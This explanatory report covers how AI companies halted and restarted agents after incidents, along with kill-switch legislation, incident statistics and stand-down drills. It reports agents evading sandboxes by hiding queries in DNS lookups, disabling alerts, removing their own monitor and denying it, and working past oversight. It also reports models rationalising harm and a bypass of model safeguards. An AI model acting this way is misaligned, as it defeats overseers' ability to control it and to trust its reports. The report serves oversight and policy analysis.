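Anthropic's view of the cause changed after it halted the work. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. The company had also missed a fourth incident, from January. By the time it published this assessment, most of the halted work had resumed.

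Part of the repair did not depend on the diagnosis, because Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were thinking. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

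### The return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

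The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. In its tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model.

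Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June, but some of the model's earlier users were still waiting for access on 30 June. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 that day, and the model returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, which made the restored product slightly less useful.

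Perez describes this return as "sequenced and conditioned on evidence", and notes that current rules on stopping AI barely cover it. The return was also unusual because the developer did not have the final say.

### OpenAI's September pause

A gap in a network filter led to OpenAI's next halt. An internal research model was asked to identify a person from biographical clues and a writing sample. Its sandbox blocked direct requests to search engines but did not filter the lookups that translate website names into network addresses. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the model hid questions in the website names it looked up and got answers from a public chatbot.

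OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alert less than 12 minutes after the first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The agent kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, the automatic stop did not work as expected and there was confusion about whether to end the experiment.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

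OpenAI paused frontier AI training for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its research environments, and according to its account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws they had used, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route may exist.

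Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI did not restart everything. It abandoned further training of the model that had escaped, and it no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training. They use stored copies of web pages instead. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the restriction on live access will continue until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, which is another condition without a stated test. Clubic adds that OpenAI now requires a simulated attack on its defences before every major training run.

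### Return conditions compared

| Halt | Length | Condition for return | Public before the restart? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not stated | New safeguards catch earlier failures | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's RL on models for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Until 28 August | More evidence of good behaviour, and safer training environments | In general terms | OpenAI |
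| Anthropic's evaluations and RL environments | Brief to several weeks; some still off on 31 August | New blocking software, isolation and partner practices | Only for work still off on 31 August | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | The government lifts its controls | Yes, but not what would satisfy the government | US government |
| OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | In general terms | OpenAI |

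None of these halts began with a full public statement of what would end it. OpenAI came closest with its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to a pause if a model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI worked out the detailed security requirements for resuming after the halt had begun, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was preparing to change the wider rules while much of the work was still paused. Although the new requirements were stricter than the old ones, an outsider could not have used the published rules to check whether the restart was justified.

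New incidents followed some of the restarts. The September escape came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. In early October, days after training resumed again, two agents doing internal programming work weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Clubic reports that one switched off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI says both agents took ordinary coding instructions as permission.

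These incidents suggest that watching for the old fault is not enough, because a restarted system can fail in a new way, and the failure may affect the safeguards themselves. They do not prove that OpenAI restarted too early. The October agents did not escape to the internet, so the September repair may have worked as intended. Better monitoring also finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed.

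Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. They chose the tests, graded the results and decided what to publish, and most of the press coverage repeats their statements. An incident that a company missed or did not disclose would not appear in the record.

### Commercial pressure and outside evaluators

Every day a model is halted, the company loses money and ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to find the evidence for restarting sufficient. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but it decides what is unacceptable. Even an honest team can restart a faulty agent if it keeps retesting. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the team makes a small, ineffective adjustment after each failure and accepts the first pass, the agent has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

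Competition may also affect what companies admit. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that both companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

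However, both companies made sacrifices. OpenAI delayed its largest run and gave up on a model, and Anthropic kept some environments off after most of the others had returned. Commercial pressure can also favour caution, since another public break-in would be expensive. The objection is therefore not conclusive, but an outsider still cannot tell from these points whether a restart was sound or hasty.

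Outside evaluators could judge whether the evidence supports a restart, if they see it beforehand and can publish what they find. So far their role has been narrower. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

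OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public on 22 October, after training had restarted twice. The review was valuable because it found flaws that OpenAI needed to fix, but it gave the public no independent basis for judging either restart when it happened.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. The terms are generous, but Anthropic agreed to them after most of the paused work had resumed. Of these outside reviews, only CAISI's testing of Fable 5 is known to have covered the new safeguards before a restart, and the public account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic.

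Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators work inside AI companies, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. This would be useful for restarts if evaluators could agree on the tests before the repair begins, repeat them afterwards and publish any disagreement. The purchasing company can do something similar on a small scale by having its auditor set the test and check the first 300 payments.

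### When to wait for evidence

A company should wait for evidence before restarting an agent if the fault lies in the agent or its safeguards, or if a timer should only extend the halt when it runs out, as with a suspected attack. The payments agent that trusted a fraudster's email meets both conditions. If the quotes agent stops because a supplier's website is down, a timer and a test call are enough.

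A staged restart also requires a way to reproduce the failure, work that the company can hand back in small portions, and staff with time to check the results. If the company cannot reproduce the failure, it can still restart the agent with narrower permissions so that the same fault would do less damage. OpenAI did this when it replaced the live internet with stored pages.

Without a deadline, a halt that depends on evidence can drag on because nobody is gathering any. The company should set a date for reviewing the evidence, but keep the agent halted if the review is late or inconclusive.

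## Who may stop and restart agents, and how the power is tested

Someone must have the right to order each stop and restart. At least five parties can hold part of that right, and their powers overlap.

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The task they gave the agent | Stop other people's tasks |
| The organisation running the agent | Its own harness, credentials and queues | Switch off the model for others, or stop a supplier's agent |
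| The model provider | Replies from its model, for one customer or for all | Recall actions the model has already requested |
| The cloud host | The servers that the harness runs on | Stop a copy running elsewhere |
| The state | Whatever the law allows it to order | Carry out the stop without the firms involved |

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop AI embedded in business software. Ideally, the vendor and customer settle this in their contract before an incident. The contract should state when the vendor may suspend service, how much warning it must give, and who decides when service resumes.

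Legal duties can also fall on a party that lacks the means to act. Perez explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's legal duties. The firm that trained the model may still operate it, and so be better able than that company to stop the system.

### Separate rights to stop and restart

It makes sense to let anyone stop most agents but leave restarting to someone who can judge whether it is safe, as with an escalator. Stopping a payments agent requires only a reason to think something is wrong, whereas restarting it requires knowing what was wrong and whether it has been fixed. An unnecessary pause delays invoices, but a mistaken restart can send money that can't be recovered.

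The power to stop agents is no use if nobody uses it. Perez describes how a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A company should therefore name the people it expects to stop agents, and promise not to punish them for honest mistakes.

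An agent can also be too easy to stop. In another case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should check who is giving an order and whether that person is allowed to give it.

### An assignment for the purchasing company

The purchasing company could divide the powers like this:

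| Person or system | May stop | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee who uses the system | The payments agent, by pausing it | Nothing |
| Automatic monitor | Any agent that exceeds a fixed limit | An agent stopped by an outage, after a successful test call |
| Engineer on duty | Any agent, including by suspending its credentials | Agents stopped for maintenance or an outage |
| Finance manager, or a named deputy | Any agent | The payments and contracts agents after an error or suspected fraud, once the required evidence is in |
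| Bank, model provider or cloud host | Its own service | Its own service, but not the company's agents |

Each stop must be lifted separately. If the finance manager halts the payments agent for suspected fraud and the model provider then has an outage, payments must not restart when the outage ends.

At night, the engineer on duty should be able to stop any agent without waking a manager. If nobody acknowledges an alarm within five minutes, the monitor should pause the payments agent and call a deputy. The agent can pay out £12,000 in those five minutes, so a serious alarm should pause it immediately.

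The engineer should not restart the agent alone after an unexplained error. If the agent stops at 02:00 and the finance manager reviews the evidence at 08:00, 2,160 invoices will be waiting. At 10 payments a minute, the agent would take nine hours to clear the backlog because new invoices keep arriving. The delay is inconvenient, but a hijacked agent could pay out £864,000 in the same six hours if no spending limit stopped it. Staff can pay a few urgent invoices by hand.

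Perez suggests another safeguard, a legally required delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. If the bank held each payment for 30 minutes, the company could still recover up to £72,000 when someone stopped the agent. The company could ask its bank for such a delay without waiting for a law, though urgent payments would need an exception.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

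Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his classification rules. He then had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible.

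When the two disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had set before resolving the disagreements. If those rules did not settle it, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of those incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as stopping the system.

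| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by its developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

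The pattern was different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 cases involving these systems, and authority in only 5. The 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system, so they are weak evidence about agents that pay invoices. Agentic systems were more likely to be stopped than non-agentic ones (32% against 18%). A system resisted being stopped in only two incidents in the whole set.

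The database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop mechanisms. The incidents in the database are also skewed towards recent and visible harms such as deepfakes.

Classification by language models adds more uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, Claude and Codex agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the classification of 5. The main result still held among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, where 82.6% had no stop.

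The finding about missing authority is weaker because, as Perez acknowledges, it depends heavily on how he classified harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms. His rules treated such harm as a legal gap, and both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

### What existing laws and guidance require

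Perez also examined forty laws, standards, company policies and other texts that govern AI. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for action on a service or its use, such as suspending the service.

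None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume. The table shows how much some of the main provisions cover.

| Text | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | What counts as the required "safe state", and how to restart |
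| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users must carry out an emergency shutdown on request to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless they have good cause to refuse | Which government agency should make the request |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; state agencies can also order a suspension or recall | Who may authorise a return to service |
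| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system should be "in place and applied" | Enforcement, because the framework is voluntary |

The EU act does not define "safe state", which matters for an agent that makes payments. An abrupt halt may leave a payment unrecorded, which is hardly a safe state. The act also gives no public authority the power to use the built-in stop. Article 26(5) requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if following the instructions may create a risk. An agent that pays ordinary invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

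Non-binding guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies recommends giving agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access. By that standard, the company's use of an agent for payments is questionable. The company could come closer to meeting the standard by having the agent prepare payments for staff to send.

According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already in use. He adds that the voluntary accord American AI companies signed at the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting models.

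### Bills in the US Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from customers in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

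The bill therefore covers slowing as well as stopping, and Perez notes that it would require companies to preserve the model and its operating data after a stop. It is weaker on dependent systems, because its stopping measures act on the developer's own technology and not on every agent connected to it. The department would, however, have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not limit how long an order lasts or set conditions for restarting.

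Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to that incident either. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

The related bills had made little progress by late September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

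| Bill | Latest reported status | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced on 15 September | Standards and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, on controlling agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act, House version | Introduced on 24 September | Human control over complex AI systems |
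| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate version | An attempt to fast-track it failed on 16 September | An "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems |

The published descriptions of the last three bills do not mention slowdowns, dependent agents or conditions for restarting. The standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act could cover all of these, but NIST would have to write them first.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form AI legislation will take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches, but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain.

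The PAUSE Act, an earlier California bill that did not become law, did set a condition for resuming. After repeated signs that a user was in crisis, a companion chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

### The stand-down drill

Having the authority to stop agents does not prove that the stop works. ITPro reports that in a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

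A stand-down drill directly tests the power to stop an agent. Homeland Security Newswire describes it as checking that an agent told to stop can no longer access any systems and is no longer doing anything. An organisation should test its agents while they work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

The purchasing company could run the drill on a copy of its system with a simulated bank:

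1. Start all the agents and give them a realistic queue of work. Include a payment in flight, a pending approval and a sub-agent that is just starting.
2. Raise an alarm without telling the engineer on duty when to expect it.
3. Record when the engineer orders the stop and when the simulated bank receives its last instruction.
4. Compare the register of agents with the processes still running on the servers.
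5. Try every old credential with a harmless call.
6. Keep watching for longer than the longest schedule or retry interval. If a job runs every hour, ten quiet minutes prove little.
7. Restart the agents and check for lost or repeated payments.

Trying the credentials matters because some software checks permissions only at start-up, so a running agent may keep using a permission after an operator has revoked it in the control panel. The six cyber agencies describe a support agent that kept relying on saved permission decisions after an attacker had compromised one of its components.

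The agencies also warn that models may behave differently during a test, so a drill should rely on the bank's records, not the agents' cooperation.

| Measure | Invented result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to order | 4 minutes | The agent pays out £9,600 before anyone orders a stop |
| Time from order to last action | 40 seconds | Another £1,600 goes out |
| Agents missed | 1 of 5 | A sub-agent is absent from the register |
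| Credentials that still work | 1 of 4 | Someone could restart an agent with the old access |
| Payments lost or repeated after restart | 0 | The records survived this stop |
| Recovery time, from approval to normal service | 25 minutes | Staff have to cover urgent work for at least that long |

In this example, a clearer rule about when to stop could save much more than faster software, which could save at most £1,600. But the missed agent needs attention first because it has no known end time.

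One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop will reach every agent. Sixty drills in a row without a missed agent would suggest a failure rate below about 5%, by the formula used earlier for error-free payments. The company could reach that number by automating short drills in its test environment, and run fewer full drills with staff, including some at night. It should repeat the test whenever it adds an agent or changes a framework.

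### Emergency runbooks

A runbook is a set of written instructions for handling an incident. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends one for each critical process that depends on agents, starting with those whose loss would do the most damage. It should cover:

- the conditions for switching to manual work
- step-by-step instructions and the access that staff will need
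- main and backup contacts
- how long each procedure should take
- the criteria for returning to automated work.

AWS warns against storing the runbook in a system that the failure could take down, and recommends offline copies. More than one or two people should be able to follow the runbook. Staff should talk through the steps every three months and practice the manual procedures twice a year, outside the live system.

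One of AWS's example triggers is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That may suit an outage, but it is far too loose for wrong payments. The payments agent sends £36,000 in 15 minutes, so £18,000 could be paid wrongly before staff took over. A false invoice that the bank processes normally might not even count as an error.

The company also needs a realistic estimate of how many people manual work would require. If one payment takes a person three minutes, it would need 18 people to match the agent's 6 payments a minute. The runbook should therefore list which invoices staff will pay first and which can wait.

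### Disruption and misuse

The main worry about mandatory switches is that a stop could harm people who did nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business "overnight", especially if officials act too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

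The purchasing company is far too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover it, but an order against its model provider could halt all its agents at once. Barlet and Guccione recommend listing the processes that depend on each model and preparing a fallback for the most important ones. The company should include the loss of its model in its drills. If it plans to switch to another model, it needs to test that model beforehand and make sure the switch cannot bypass a stop the company itself has ordered.

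A mandatory switch could also be misused. An attacker might impersonate an official to shut down a competitor, or a government might order a stop for weak or undisclosed reasons. The US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it restricted Claude Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the department reconsidered it.

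These risks count more against a broad power to order stops than against a duty to be able to carry them out. A developer that can suspend one customer or one pattern of use has an alternative to switching off everybody. Perez proposes that an emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still needed. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted.

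Those limits would make it harder for a temporary stop to become permanent by default, and customers would know what has to happen before their service returns. But the limits would not prevent every bad order, and there may not be time to check them in an emergency.
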